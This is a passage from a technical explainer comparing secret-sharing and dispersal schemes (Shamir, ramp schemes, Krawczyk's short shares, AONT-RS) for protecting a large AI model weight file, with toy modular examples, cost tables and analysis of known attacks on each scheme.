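| Holders who learn nothing (p) | Share | Total | Random data | Two shares reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dispersal) | 0.67 TB | 3.33 TB | none | two thirds of the file's bits |
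| 1 | 1 TB | 5 TB | 1 TB | half of the file's bits |
| 2 (Shamir) | 2 TB | 10 TB | 4 TB | nothing |

The polynomial 11 + 8x + 5x² also works for p = 1, with 11 and 8 as the data blocks s₁ and s₂ and 5 as the random coefficient. A's value of 7 fits every possible pair of blocks, because each pair gives 7 for exactly one random coefficient. But A and B can combine their values to cancel the random coefficient, which leaves the equation 3s₁ + 2s₂ = 15 modulo 17. Of the 256 possible pairs of blocks, 15 satisfy it.

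In the classic ramp schemes, as *Secure Distributed Storage* (2024) explains, the leak grows in proportion to the number of shares beyond p. Some later definitions are weaker. The one in *SEC* (2026) guarantees nothing about groups whose size is between the two thresholds, so some of those groups might even recover the whole secret. An owner who uses a "ramp scheme" should check which definition the software follows.

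### Is a partial leak acceptable?

Blakley and Meadows thought a partial leak was sometimes acceptable. In their example, a magazine keeps a mailing list on 12 rolls of magnetic tape and wants to be able to restore it from any four of six boxes. Shamir's scheme would need 72 rolls. A ramp scheme with p = 1 would need 24, but a competitor who stole three boxes would know something about the list, though probably not enough to use it. They compare this to locking a glass door, which makes sense if the likely intruders are a nuisance rather than a serious threat.

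Krawczyk objects that counting the bits such schemes leak is easy but does not show how much those bits matter or how hard they are to extract. He adds that an attacker with a few shares can efficiently rule out particular values of the secret. An attacker who suspects that the hidden file is a certain leaked model could confirm or reject that suspicion with two shares of the p = 1 scheme.

The weight file illustrates his objection. Two shares of the p = 1 scheme reveal 16 bits about each pair of parameters, which is half the pair's length. But the pair contains only about 21 to 23 bits of information, so the attacker may learn more than 70% of it.

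It also matters which bits leak. *Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Iwamoto and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that a polynomial ramp scheme can reveal a whole block of the secret to holders too few to recover all of it. In its example, which works modulo 17, any four holders can recover both blocks of the secret and any two learn nothing, but holders 3, 6 and 15 can compute one block exactly from 5s₂ = 7V₃ + 9V₆ + V₁₅, where V_i is the share of holder i. Iwamoto and Yamamoto consider a partial leak harmless if the secret is meaningless with a part missing, but not if it consists of separately useful items, such as a name and a bank account number. A model's layers are probably somewhere in between.

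A strong ramp scheme prevents such exact leaks. Three shares in that example would still reveal half the information in the secret, but nothing about either block alone. The owner can build a strong scheme by mixing the blocks with a suitable public matrix before sharing them, without using more storage. The definition assumes that the blocks are random and independent, so an owner of weights should compress the weights first.

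Kapusta and colleagues accept plain dispersal where speed and storage are tight and the data needs only modest protection. The weights of a valuable model need more than that. A ramp scheme is easier to justify if the owner has many holders and good reason to think that no more than p of them will ever be compromised. With 20 holders, t = 15 and p = 5, each share of the 2 TB file is 0.2 TB and the total is 4 TB, twice the size of the file. Any five holders learn nothing, whatever their computing power, and the file survives the loss of any other five. Shamir's scheme would need 40 TB for the same secrecy, but it could survive 14 losses.

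The owner has to find 20 holders who are really independent, and p has to be at least the total number of holders the attacker compromises over the life of the shares, not just the number compromised at one time. In the five-holder scheme with p = 1, an attacker who compromises A on day 100 and B on day 200 has half the file's bits before compromising C.

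## How does Krawczyk's scheme get short shares that still keep the secret?

Dispersal leaks because every fragment contains information about the weights. If the owner encrypts the file first, the fragments contain only ciphertext. The key is so short that splitting it with perfect secrecy adds almost nothing to each share. Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* combines these steps. In this scheme, each of the five holders stores a 0.67 TB fragment of the encrypted 2 TB weight file and a 32-byte share of the key.

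### Encrypt, disperse, share the key

To split a file F among n holders with threshold t, the owner takes four steps:

1. Draw a fresh random key K and encrypt the file, which gives the ciphertext E = Enc_K(F).
2. Disperse E into n fragments, E₁ to E_n.
3. Split K with Shamir's scheme into n key shares, K₁ to K_n.
4. Give holder i the pair (E_i, K_i), sending K_i over a private channel.

The owner then erases the key, the file and the complete ciphertext. To rebuild the model, a loading machine collects the pairs from any t holders, reassembles E from the fragments, computes K from the key shares, and decrypts E with K.

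In this example, the file is again the blocks 11, 8 and 5 from the earlier examples, and the key is 7. The cipher adds 7, 7² and 7³ to the three blocks, modulo 17. Those numbers reduce to 7, 15 and 3, so the ciphertext is 1, 6, 8. This cipher is worthless as protection because it has only 17 possible keys, but the steps are those of the real scheme. Holder i's fragment is the value of 1 + 6x + 8x² at x = i. Their key share is the value of 7 + 2x + 9x² at the same point, where 2 and 9 are random coefficients.

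| Holder | Fragment | Key share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 4 |

A, B and C can use the same multipliers as before. For the key, they compute 3·1 − 3·13 + 9 = −27, which is 7 modulo 17. For the first ciphertext block, they compute 3·15 − 3·11 + 6 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. Subtracting the key, 7, from the ciphertext block, 1, gives −6, which is 11 modulo 17, the first block of the file.

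Here the fragment and the key share are equally long. With the weight file, the fragment is about 21 billion times as long as the key share. Each holder stores

|F|/t + |K|

bytes, where |K| is the length of the key. The five holders together store 3.33 TB and 160 bytes, so the extra storage is about two thirds of the file. Krawczyk gives it as 66%, against 400% for ordinary secret sharing.

The amount of random data needed shrinks even more, from 4 TB to 96 bytes, with 32 for the key and 64 for the two coefficients. That is 768 bits, few enough for an owner who distrusts every random-number generator to produce by tossing a coin.

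Encryption also removes the weaknesses of fragments made from the unencrypted file. Equal groups of weights no longer give equal values, and nobody without the key can test whether a fragment comes from a particular public model. The owner can use a systematic code, which copies pieces of its input directly into some fragments, because those pieces are now ciphertext. Compression still has to come before encryption, since ciphertext doesn't compress.

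Krawczyk's scheme is fast enough for large files. Giuliari and Wüst (2026) timed it on an Apple laptop in *Physalia*, a system for controlling access to files in public storage. They used a systematic code, ten holders and a threshold of six. Including checks against tampering, the laptop split a 1 GB file at 48.3 gigabits per second. It rebuilt the file at 77.6 gigabits per second when the six plain pieces were available, and at 33.8 when it had to recompute some of them. At those rates, a 2 TB file would take five and a half minutes to split and between three and eight minutes to rebuild. The timings leave out disks and networks, which would slow this down considerably.

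### Why two holders learn nothing

Krawczyk's proof turns any attack on the shares into an attack on the cipher. Suppose the owner splits one of two files of equal length, m₀ or m₁, and some efficient procedure P can tell which from the shares of A and B. More exactly, the probability that P outputs 1 differs by δ between the two files. A codebreaker who has E, an encryption of m₀ or m₁ under an unknown key, can then use P as follows:

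1. Disperse E. This takes no key, and gives exactly the fragments that A and B would have.
2. Draw two random 32-byte strings, to stand in for the key shares of A and B.
3. Run P on the fragments and the invented key shares, and adopt its output as the guess.

The invented key shares are as good as real ones. In a 3-of-5 Shamir scheme, any two shares are uniformly random whatever the key is. P therefore receives input with the same distribution as in a real attack, and the codebreaker's guess also differs by δ between the two files:

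|Pr[guess = 1 given Enc_K(m₀)] − Pr[guess = 1 given Enc_K(m₁)]| = δ.

If the cipher is secure up to ε, then δ is at most ε. The codebreaker needs only a few minutes more than P, for the dispersal, so the scheme is practically as hard to break as the cipher itself. Krawczyk stresses that this lets owners judge the scheme by whatever cipher they use. His example was DES, the standard cipher of the time, whose 56-bit keys are short enough that computers can now try them all.

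The codebreaker has all of E and could run P on every fragment, not just two. Krawczyk's proof gives the attacking procedure all n fragments along with t − 1 key shares. An attacker who has copied the entire ciphertext and compromised two of the five holders therefore still has to break the cipher. This matters for the two-step attack, in which the attacker obtains the ciphertext first.

The dispersal therefore contributes nothing to the proof, and the threshold protects only the key. An attacker with three key shares can decrypt any copy of the ciphertext, wherever it came from. Splitting the ciphertext into fragments also adds little protection if the cipher fails. Many ciphers generate a keystream, a long string of random-looking bits, and combine it with the file by exclusive-or. An attacker who has found the key can compute the keystream, disperse it, and subtract the result from a stolen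 fragment to get a fragment of the unencrypted weights. Two such fragments would reveal as much as they do when the weights are dispersed without encryption.

Krawczyk's proof requires only that the cipher hide one file under one key from an attacker who has seen no other use of that key. This is enough because every secret gets a fresh key, and an owner who reuses a key loses this protection. If the owner encrypts two versions of a model with the same key, and therefore the same keystream, anyone with both ciphertexts can combine them to cancel the keystream and get the exclusive-or of the two weight files.

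### Keeping the ciphertext in one place

In 1979, Shamir presented threshold schemes as a tool for managing keys. Encryption can protect data, but encrypting the key only creates another key to protect. His simpler arrangement, plain key sharing, splits the key into shares and leaves the ciphertext whole, in one store or in several copies. Krawczyk's scheme shares the key in the same way but also disperses the ciphertext.

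Since Krawczyk's proof lets the attacker have the whole ciphertext, it covers plain key sharing too. Both arrangements rely on the same cipher and the same key shares. They differ in how much they store, how many sites the owner can lose, and how many sites an attacker has to rob:

| Ciphertext stored as | Total storage | Sites the owner can lose | Sites that yield the whole ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
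| One copy | 2 TB | none | 1 |
| Three copies | 6 TB | 2 | any 1 |
| Five fragments, any three enough | 3.33 TB | 2 | any 3 |

Three copies of the ciphertext are somewhat more dependable than five fragments, although both survive two losses. If each site is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three copies are unavailable about one time in a million, while three or more of the five fragments are unavailable about one time in 100,000. But the owner also needs three of five key holders. If they are as unreliable as the sites, too few of them are available about one time in 100,000, however many copies of the ciphertext there are.

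Having to steal from three sites is a much bigger obstacle if different organisations run them than if one administrator's password opens all three.

The fragments and the key shares can also have different thresholds. An owner could upload the encrypted file to a service that already splits files into 20 pieces, any 17 of which can rebuild the file, and split the key among five officers so that any three can recover it. The proof still applies because it does not depend on the fragments being hard to get.

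Splitting only the key also keeps shares small under complicated access rules. Under the four-holder rule that Capocelli and colleagues studied, at least one holder must store 3 TB or more if the weight file is shared, but the same lower bound is only 48 bytes for its key. Krawczyk notes that his scheme can easily follow such rules when sharing the key, but that dispersing the data to match is difficult. Keeping the whole ciphertext in one store avoids this difficulty because the data is not dispersed.

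With plain key sharing, an owner may be tempted to use one key for everything. Krawczyk discusses this problem for escrow agencies, which hold shares of a key so that they can jointly open someone's messages when the law requires it. Once they reconstruct the key to read one message, they can read every past or future message encrypted under it. He would rather share each message separately, which short shares make practical. A model owner can get the same effect by using a fresh key for each weight file, which requires each holder to store one more 32-byte share per file.

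Giuliari and Wüst object to key sharing because a key is so easy to leak. If outsiders can fetch the ciphertext, a reader who has legitimately rebuilt some data can pass it on by sending them only the key. For a weight file, this reader could be an employee at the loading machine who copies down 64 characters. In Physalia, by contrast, public storage contains each server's share encrypted for that server alone. Outsiders can't use these shares, so the reader has to send them practically the whole file, 2 TB instead of 32 bytes. Servers that collude with the reader reduce this amount in proportion. With t = 3, one colluding server reduces it to 1.33 TB and two to 0.67 TB.

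This advantage comes from restricting access to the fragments, not from dispersing them. If three fragments of a ciphertext were public, anyone with a leaked key could decrypt them just as they could decrypt a single file. An owner who shares only the key can get much of the same benefit by restricting access to the ciphertext, even though it is unreadable without the key.

### When a holder returns a false share

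So far, every holder has returned what the owner gave them, but a corrupt holder might return something else. A false key share leads to a wrong key, which decrypts the file to noise. A false fragment can do subtler damage. With a keystream cipher and a systematic code, a holder who flips a bit in one of the plain pieces flips the same bit of a weight, so they can alter the model without being able to read the weight.

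If f holders may lie, f must be less than t, or the liars form a quorum. At least t honest holders must also remain, so f can be at most n − t. In the 3-of-5 scheme, both conditions allow at most two liars. The loading machine could try every trio of shares until one gives a working model, but with two liars only one of the ten trios contains no liar, and each attempt has to process 2 TB. With 20 holders, a threshold of 11 and nine liars, only one of the 167,960 possible groups contains no liar. *Reimagining Secret Sharing* (Bellare, Dai and Rogaway, 2020) adds authenticity and error correction to secret sharing. But its check applies to the rebuilt secret, so recovery may still mean trying up to 2^n subsets, as Giuliari and Wüst point out.

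It is better to identify false shares before rebuilding anything. Krawczyk first considers having the owner digitally sign each fragment and key share. A signature adds little to a share's size, but the loading machine needs the owner's public key, and the shares need timestamps so that a holder can't return an old share whose signature is still valid.

Krawczyk prefers a method he calls distributed fingerprints, which he explains in the patent *Distributed fingerprints for information integrity verification* (1996). The owner computes a hash of each share, a short string that changes unpredictably if the share changes, and encodes each hash into pieces with an error-correcting code. Every holder stores one piece of every hash. The loading machine can then recover the true hashes even if some holders lie about their pieces, and it discards any share that doesn't match its hash. In the simplest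 version, each holder keeps a full copy of all five hashes, 160 bytes in total, and the loading machine accepts the majority version. The method requires a hash function and an honest majority, but no keys or identities.

Krawczyk did not prove that these fingerprints leave the secret safe, and with some ciphers they don't. Bellare and Rogaway (2007), in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, found an attack in which a single holder of a 2-of-3 scheme can tell which of two files the owner split. The cipher is the one-time pad, every holder keeps a full copy of the ciphertext C, and every holder keeps all the hashes. Holder A proceeds as follows:

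1. For each candidate file m₀ and m₁, compute the key that would turn it into C, which is C ⊕ m₀ or C ⊕ m₁.
2. For each of these keys, work out B's key share. In a 2-of-3 scheme the shares lie on a straight line, so the key and A's own share determine B's.
3. Hash each candidate for B's share together with C, and compare the result with the stored hash of B's share.

The right file gives a match, and a wrong one does so only if two different inputs have the same hash, which has probability at most 2^−h for a hash of h bits. But a hash is deterministic, so anyone who can guess a share can check the guess.

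The one-time pad has perfect secrecy, so it more than meets the only requirement that Krawczyk stated for the cipher, that one encryption should not reveal which of two files it contains. But anyone who knows a file and its ciphertext can calculate the pad. Bellare and Rogaway therefore add a second requirement: an attacker who chooses a file and sees its encryption must not be able to find the key. With both requirements they prove that the fingerprinted scheme is secure for any threshold. Against an attacker who computes q hashes, the advantage (the difference δ from before) is at most

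Adv_ind + 2qn · Adv_key + (2q + n²)/2^h,

where Adv_ind is the best advantage in telling two encryptions apart and Adv_key is the best chance of finding the key, both for attackers with similar computing time. For n = 5, a 256-bit hash and 2^80 hash computations, the last term is about 2^−175. If nothing beats guessing keys at random, the middle term is about 2^−93. Both are negligible.

Their proof has two cases. If the attacker has at most t − 2 shares, any further key share is unpredictable even to someone who knows the key, so the attacker has no good guesses to check. If the attacker has t − 1 shares and correctly guesses another, they can compute the key from the t shares, which the second requirement rules out. The proof assumes the hash function is perfectly random, a common idealisation that no real function fully satisfies.

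Bellare and Rogaway also show that the second requirement is necessary. If a cipher doesn't meet it, some version of the fingerprinted scheme leaks. This matters little to the owner of a weight file, because the usual ways of using AES meet both requirements, and a one-time pad for a 2 TB file would need a 2 TB key, which would save no space. Bellare and Rogaway were thinking of file systems that might use a pad for very short files. They left open whether any cipher with keys much shorter than its messages could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

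Their repair replaces each hash with a commitment, which the owner computes from the share and a random string. The commitment reveals practically nothing about the share, but nobody can later pass off a different share as the original. Each holder keeps the random string for their own share, so a corrupt holder who guesses someone else's share can no longer check the guess. The bound becomes Adv_ind + 4ε, where ε measures how much the commitments reveal. The proof needs neither the second requirement nor the idealised hash, and it covers any access rule. Chen, Laing and Martin (2016) made a similar robust version of AONT-RS, a scheme that hides the key in the data.

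Giuliari and Wüst also use signatures, but the loading machine doesn't need to know the owner's public key beforehand. The owner generates a new signing key pair for each file, signs every share, attaches the public key to each one, and deletes the signing key. The loading machine accepts the public key that at least t shares agree on. Fewer than t holders are corrupt, so they can't get a key of their own accepted. An old share carries a different public key, which also deals with replays.

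The signature and public key take up 96 bytes per share for any number of holders. In the 3-of-5 scheme, the formulas give 128 bytes for fingerprints and 144 for hash-based commitments. These differences are negligible next to a 0.67 TB fragment, and speed isn't a deciding factor either. For a 1 GB file with ten holders and a threshold of six, splitting took 18% to 19% longer with signatures than with the other two methods, while rebuilding took about the same time. Simplicity seems the best argument for signatures, because the loading machine can check each share on its own.

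All of these methods assume that the dealer, who splits the file, is honest. That is reasonable when the owner is protecting their own model. If the holders include outsiders, such as a regulator who wants to be sure that the shares rebuild a file, they would need verifiable secret sharing, which also detects a dishonest dealer. Krawczyk left open whether that is possible with short shares.

### Saving the last 21 bytes

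In Krawczyk's scheme, the key shares take up n times the length of the key. Aureliano and colleagues reduce this to n/t times, the same ratio as for the file. Their idea is that Shamir's polynomial needs random coefficients and ciphertext already looks random, so it can supply them. The owner cuts t − 1 blocks from the start of the ciphertext, E₁ to E_{t−1}, each as long as the key, and forms

f(x) = K + E₁x + … + E_{t−1}x^{t−1}.

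Holder i receives f(i) and a fragment of the remaining ciphertext. Any t holders can work out the whole polynomial, which gives them the key and the missing ciphertext blocks together. Since the blocks travel inside the key shares, the owner has less ciphertext to disperse, and each share has length

|K| + (|F| − (t − 1)|K|)/t = (|F| + |K|)/t.

For a 1,024-bit secret, a 256-bit key and a 2-of-3 scheme, each share has 640 bits, compared with 768 in Krawczyk's scheme and 1,024 in Shamir's. For the weight file, the saving over Krawczyk's scheme is two thirds of a 32-byte key, or about 21 bytes per holder. The five holders together save 107 bytes out of 3.33 TB.

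Aureliano and colleagues, who presented the scheme at an information theory conference in June 2025, also prove that it is optimal if no efficient program can compress the ciphertext and every bit of the key matters for decryption. Any t shares must then contain |F| + |K| bits between them. The proof also assumes that t shares have to yield a full-length ciphertext and a separate key, so it leaves open whether a different kind of computational scheme could do better.

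This saving weakens the protection of the key. The whole ciphertext and one share are enough to compute the key in the new scheme, whereas in Krawczyk's scheme even the whole ciphertext and two key shares reveal nothing about it. With the toy key 7 and the ciphertext 1, 6, 8, the polynomial is 7 + x + 6x², and A's value is 14. Anyone who has the ciphertext and A's value can subtract 1 and 6 from 14 to get the key. The owner must therefore never keep an undispersed copy of the ciphertext, even as a backup.

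The secrecy proof also has a gap. It replaces the ciphertext blocks with random ones, on the ground that nobody can tell the difference without the key, but the polynomial adds the key to blocks that depend on it. For example, a cipher could combine the first 16 bytes of the file with the first half of the key by exclusive-or, and encrypt the rest with a keystream generated from the other half. This cipher meets the paper's definition of security. In the paper's 2-of-3 example, the first holder receives K + E₁, where the plus sign means exclusive-or. The first half of the key cancels, so that holder can read the first 16 bytes of the file.

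No such cancellation is known for AES as people normally use it, and a stronger assumption about the cipher might close the gap. But an owner with terabytes to store has no reason to take the risk to save 21 bytes per holder.

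## What changes if the key is hidden in the data instead of held by people?

In Krawczyk's scheme, each holder keeps a share of the key next to a fragment of the ciphertext. AONT-RS, which Resch and Plank published in 2011, has no key shares. The owner masks the key with a hash of the ciphertext and stores the masked key as part of the data. Anyone who collects t fragments can work out the key, so nobody has to keep it. AONT stands for all-or-nothing transform, which hides the key, and RS stands for Reed-Solomon, a standard erasure code.

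### The all-or-nothing transform

Ronald Rivest introduced the transform in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997) to make short keys harder to guess. Export rules then limited some products to 40-bit keys. An attacker who tries every key normally has to decrypt only one block of ciphertext to test each one. Rivest designed the transform so that each test requires decrypting the whole message. An eight-megabyte message then takes about a million times as long to attack, as if the key had 60 bits instead of 40. A 2 TB weight file in 16-byte blocks would add almost 37 bits to the effective key length.

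The transform turns a message into a slightly longer "pseudo-message". Anyone who has the whole pseudo-message can efficiently recover the message, but if even one block is missing, computing anything about any block of the message is infeasible. The transform uses no secret key, so it isn't encryption, and Rivest encrypts the pseudo-message afterwards in the usual way.

His version, the package transform, starts with a random key K. For message blocks m₁ to m_s, the sender computes

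m′_i = m_i ⊕ E(K, i) for each i, and a last block m′_{s+1} = K ⊕ h₁ ⊕ … ⊕ h_s, where h_i = E(K₀, m′_i ⊕ i).

Here E(K, x) is the encryption of x under K, and K₀ is a fixed key that everyone knows. The recipient computes all the h_i from the pseudo-message and cancels them from the last block, which leaves K. If one block is missing, its h_i is unknown and hides K. Rivest omits the formal proof. He points out that this is a threshold scheme in which the blocks are the shares and all are needed.

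### How AONT-RS works

Resch and Plank leave out Rivest's second encryption and its secret key. They rely on the attacker not having the whole package. They also replace the separate h_i with a single hash of the ciphertext, which is faster. To split a file, the owner takes four steps:

1. Append a fixed value that everyone knows, the canary, to the file.
2. Draw a random key K, and encrypt the file and canary to get the ciphertext c.
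3. Append K ⊕ h(c), where h(c) is the hash of the ciphertext. This completes the package.
4. Cut the package into t pieces and compute n − t more with a systematic Reed-Solomon code.

The owner then erases the key and the complete package.

In the toy example from Krawczyk's scheme, the key 7 encrypted the blocks 11, 8 and 5 as 1, 6 and 8. Suppose the "hash" is c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ modulo 17, which gives 3, and addition replaces exclusive-or. If we leave out the canary, the last block is the key plus the hash, 7 + 3 = 10, and the package is 1, 6, 8, 10. Anyone with all four blocks can compute the hash and subtract it from 10 to get the key. Without the 8, each of the 17 possible values for that block gives a different key. If the 10 is missing instead, the hash can still be computed, but there is nothing to subtract it from.

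With the 2 TB weight file, holders A, B and C each get a third of the package, and C's third ends with the masked key. D and E get pieces computed from those thirds. A and B together don't have the masked key, while A and C have it but can't compute the hash without the middle third of the ciphertext.

An attacker with fewer than t fragments can guess either the key or the missing data. Resch (2009), in *FW*, a post to a developers' mailing list, gives the example of a 4,096-byte block split into 16 fragments, any ten of which are enough. He says an attacker with nine fragments faces 2^400 possibilities for the missing 400 or so bytes. He seems to have counted bytes as bits, since the true number is about 2^3,277, but a 256-bit key is easier to guess in either case. The missing data can be easier to guess if the message is very short. An attacker can try all 2^40 possibilities for a five-byte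 fragment, so Resch suggests padding small files. This exception doesn't apply to a weight file, because an attacker who is one fragment short is missing 0.67 TB.

This reasoning covers only guessing. Proving secrecy is harder than for Krawczyk's scheme because the masked key combines K with the hash of a ciphertext that depends on K. *Revisiting and Extending the AONT-RS scheme* (Chen, Laing and Martin, 2016) describes two ways the scheme leaks when the ciphertext is small, shows how to prevent both, and proves secrecy assuming the hash function is perfectly random. *Enhanced Threshold Schemes and their Applications* (Laing, 2018) concludes that the generalised scheme is more efficient than Krawczyk's but needs stronger assumptions.

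The storage saving hardly matters for a weight file. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the key adds only n/t times its own length to the total storage, as in Aureliano and colleagues' later scheme. With a 32-byte key and a 16-byte canary, each holder stores a third of the file plus 16 bytes, instead of a third plus 32 bytes.

### What the canary checks

After decrypting the package, the loading machine checks that the canary is intact. If a holder has altered a fragment, the hash changes, so the machine computes the wrong key and the canary decrypts to noise. A 16-byte canary would come out right by accident about once in 2^128 attempts. This prevents subtle tampering such as flipping a single bit of a weight, which a holder can do in the basic version of Krawczyk's scheme.

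The canary shows that something is wrong but not which fragment is corrupted. Accidental damage is also more serious than with ordinary encryption, because Rivest warns that one wrong bit is likely to ruin the whole message. The owner of a weight file should therefore add fingerprints or signatures, as in Krawczyk's scheme, to find the bad fragment.

Li and colleagues' system, CDStore, uses a similar scheme but replaces the random key with a hash of the file. Identical files then produce identical fragments, so the storage service needs to keep only one copy. This is useful for office backups but risky for weights, because an attacker could again test whether a stolen fragment comes from a particular model.

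### Speed and use

Resch and Plank tested AONT-RS on the production hardware of Cleversafe, the storage company that had developed the scheme in 2007. One or two client machines exchanged data with eight servers, and the processor was the bottleneck.

| Method | Writing, MB/s | Reading, MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Control (eight pieces, all needed) | 214 | 174 |
| Rabin's dispersal | 119 | 138 |
| AONT-RS, fast variant | 109 | 113 |
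| AONT-RS, secure variant | 71 | 69 |

The fast variant probably used the RC4 cipher with the MD5 hash, and the secure one probably used AES-256 with SHA-256, since Resch had listed these as options in 2009. RC4 and MD5 are obsolete. At the secure variant's speed, writing a 2 TB file would take almost eight hours.

Processors have since gained built-in instructions for AES, which moved the bottleneck to the hash. *How to Best Share a Big Secret* (Shor, Yadgar and colleagues, 2018) measured about 650 MB/s for AONT-RS on a single processor thread, and 2,160 MB/s for AES followed by Reed-Solomon. The experiments used the older hash SHA-1. SHA-256 ran at only 378 MB/s on the same machine, so hashing a 2 TB file would take about an hour and a half. When the data was written to servers in many cloud regions, the network was so slow that the methods performed about equally.

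A machine loading the weights also has to hash a whole package before it can decrypt any part of it. An owner who wants to load single layers or hash on many threads at once can divide the weight file into smaller packages, each with its own key.

The museum of broadcasting mentioned earlier used AONT-RS, in its 10-of-16 configuration, to store 40 TB of recordings at eight sites on three power grids. If each site kept two fragments, the museum could lose three sites and still recover the recordings, and a thief would have to copy the fragments from five. Broadcast recordings don't need much secrecy, so this deployment is better evidence of reliability than of security.

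IBM bought Cleversafe in October 2015, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM ups the ante on cloud storage with new ultra-secure object service* (2016). IBM's documentation page *data security encryption* describes a storage service that encrypts each object with its own key and protects the keys with an all-or-nothing transform and dispersal.

### No key to manage, and nobody to refuse

The main benefit that Resch and Plank claim is security without a separate key management system. Resch (2009), in *cleversafe says*, notes that with ordinary encryption, losing the key means losing the data, and every extra copy of the key gives a thief another place to look. In AONT-RS, the fragments protect the key as well as the data. Resch adds that many key management systems rely on public-key cryptography, which a mathematical advance or a quantum computer might break. Avoiding public-key cryptography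 isn't an advantage over splitting the key with Shamir's scheme, which doesn't need it either.

With AONT-RS, the owner of a weight file would not have to hand out key shares or replace officers who leave. But anyone who copies three of the five fragments can reconstruct the whole model. In Krawczyk's scheme, an attacker with all five fragments still needs three key shares.

Resch accepts that the owner can't keep t fragments on untrusted machines, and says that each machine must be as secure as a place where one would keep a key share. That standard is hard to meet for bulk storage, because a key share fits on a card in a safe, while a 0.67 TB fragment normally sits on a networked disk that storage staff can read. A holder in Krawczyk's scheme might also keep the key share and the fragment on the same disk, and anyone who copied that disk would get both. Krawczyk's scheme gives extra protection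 only if the holder keeps them apart, which isn't possible in AONT-RS.

Hiding the key in the data also changes who can block decryption. If five officers hold key shares, any three of them can block it by refusing to take part. With AONT-RS, only the people who run the storage can refuse. A cloud provider that stores three fragments can rebuild the model by itself, possibly without the owner's officers ever finding out. So can anyone who bribes the provider's administrator or obtains a court order against the provider.

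The owner can make the officers necessary again by encrypting the file under a key they share before applying AONT-RS. Resch says this increases confidentiality but reduces reliability. IBM's service similarly lets customers supply their own root keys. Both approaches reintroduce the key management that AONT-RS was meant to avoid.

### If the cipher or the hash breaks

Smith and colleagues object that if either the cipher or the hash function breaks, an attacker can recover plaintext from a single share. O'Whielacronx (2009), the developer of a competing storage system, had made a similar point years earlier in *FW*, arguing that with a weak cipher or hash, AONT-RS is no stronger than his own system and arguably weaker. Resch conceded that some cipher flaws would carry over to AONT-RS, but did not see why it would be weaker than O'Whielacronx's system.

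The objection about the cipher is correct. An attacker who can work out the key from a long stretch of ciphertext can decrypt A's fragment and read the first third of the weights exactly, because the fragment is the first third of the ciphertext, in order.

It applies equally to Krawczyk's scheme with a systematic code. A's fragment is again a third of the ciphertext. The key shares are still perfectly secret, but the attacker no longer needs them. Kapusta and Memmi note in *PE-AONT* (2018) that modern implementations of Krawczyk's scheme use systematic codes, and that someone with the key can decrypt part of the data from such fragments. They see key management as the only difference between the two schemes.

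A non-systematic code, which mixes all the fragments, reduces the leak. In the toy example, A's mixed fragment is 1 + 6 + 8 = 15. An attacker who knows that the key is 7 can compute the keystream 7, 15, 3, whose sum is 8 modulo 17, and subtract that sum from 15. This gives 7, the sum of the three original blocks modulo 17, but doesn't reveal any block exactly. With a systematic code, A would have the ciphertext block 1, and subtracting 7 modulo 17 would give the first original block, 11.

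If the weight file is split, the attacker would get one fragment of the unencrypted weights. With the kind of matrix Li recommends, the fragment would not reveal any single parameter with certainty. The key is also harder to find, because the fragment contains no intact ciphertext block to attack.

The result also depends on how the owner uses the cipher. In cipher-block chaining, a common alternative to a keystream, the recipient runs the cipher in reverse on each ciphertext block. This only works on whole blocks, so an attacker who has the key but only sums of blocks has no obvious way to read anything, at least if each sum combines blocks from distant parts of the file. The objection is therefore much weaker here, although this doesn't prove secrecy.

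| Fragment the attacker has | Keystream cipher | Cipher-block chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain piece of ciphertext | a third of the weights, exactly | practically the same |
| Mixed piece | sums of weights | no obvious way to read it |

The table applies to both schemes once the attacker has the key. The computed pieces that D and E hold under a systematic code count as mixed. An owner could also use AONT-RS with a non-systematic code, though Resch considers the extra work unnecessary. The leak therefore depends on the code and the cipher, not on whether people hold the key.

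The objection about the hash is weaker than it sounds, and it applies to AONT-RS but not to the basic version of Krawczyk's scheme, which doesn't use a hash. To unmask the key, an attacker would have to predict the hash of a ciphertext without having all of it. Even then, a single fragment would be enough only if it were C's, because A's and B's don't contain the masked key, and D's and E's mix it with unknown ciphertext. The known breaks of MD5 and SHA-1 are collisions, where someone constructs two inputs with the same hash, and these don't help an attacker predict the hash of data they haven't seen.

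A leaked key does the same damage as a broken cipher. Kapusta and Memmi describe two ways to limit this damage. In the Bastion scheme, the owner replaces each ciphertext block with the exclusive-or of all the others, so someone with the key still needs all but two of the blocks. In their own earlier method, the owner uses a chained cipher and spreads the bits of each block over several fragments, which reduces speed by up to 11%. A thief with the key and one fragment then can't decrypt any block. Both methods rely on a sound cipher.

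## What does each approach cost, and which is used for model weights?

For the 2 TB weight file with five holders and a threshold of three, the approach that uses the most storage takes five times as much as the one that uses the least. It also reads three times as much data whenever the owner loads the model. The ramp scheme in this table has p = 1, so a single holder learns nothing but two holders together learn half of the file's bits.

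| Approach | Total storage | Read to load the model | Random data | Losses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the file (Shamir) | 10 TB | 6 TB | 4 TB | 2 shares |
| Ramp scheme, p = 1 | 5 TB | 3 TB | 1 TB | 2 shares |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 3.33 TB + 160 bytes | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 2 fragments and 2 key shares |
| Sharing the key, one copy of the ciphertext | 2 TB + 160 bytes | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 2 key shares, but not the ciphertext |
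| Sharing the key, three copies of the ciphertext | 6 TB + 160 bytes | 2 TB + 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 2 copies and 2 key shares |

Secret sharing the key and keeping one copy of the ciphertext takes the least storage, but losing that copy destroys the model. Among the approaches that survive the loss of any two storage sites, Krawczyk's scheme needs the least space. AONT-RS needs almost the same amount but is slower because of the extra hashing. Keeping three copies of the ciphertext takes 6 TB, but it is the simplest approach to run because any one site can supply the whole ciphertext.

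The approaches also differ in what holders need. A key share fits on a card, so anyone with a safe can be a holder. A holder of a Shamir share of the file needs 2 TB of storage and either a fast connection or a disk to hand over. Many holders would have to rent that storage, and the storage company could then copy the share.

### Loading times

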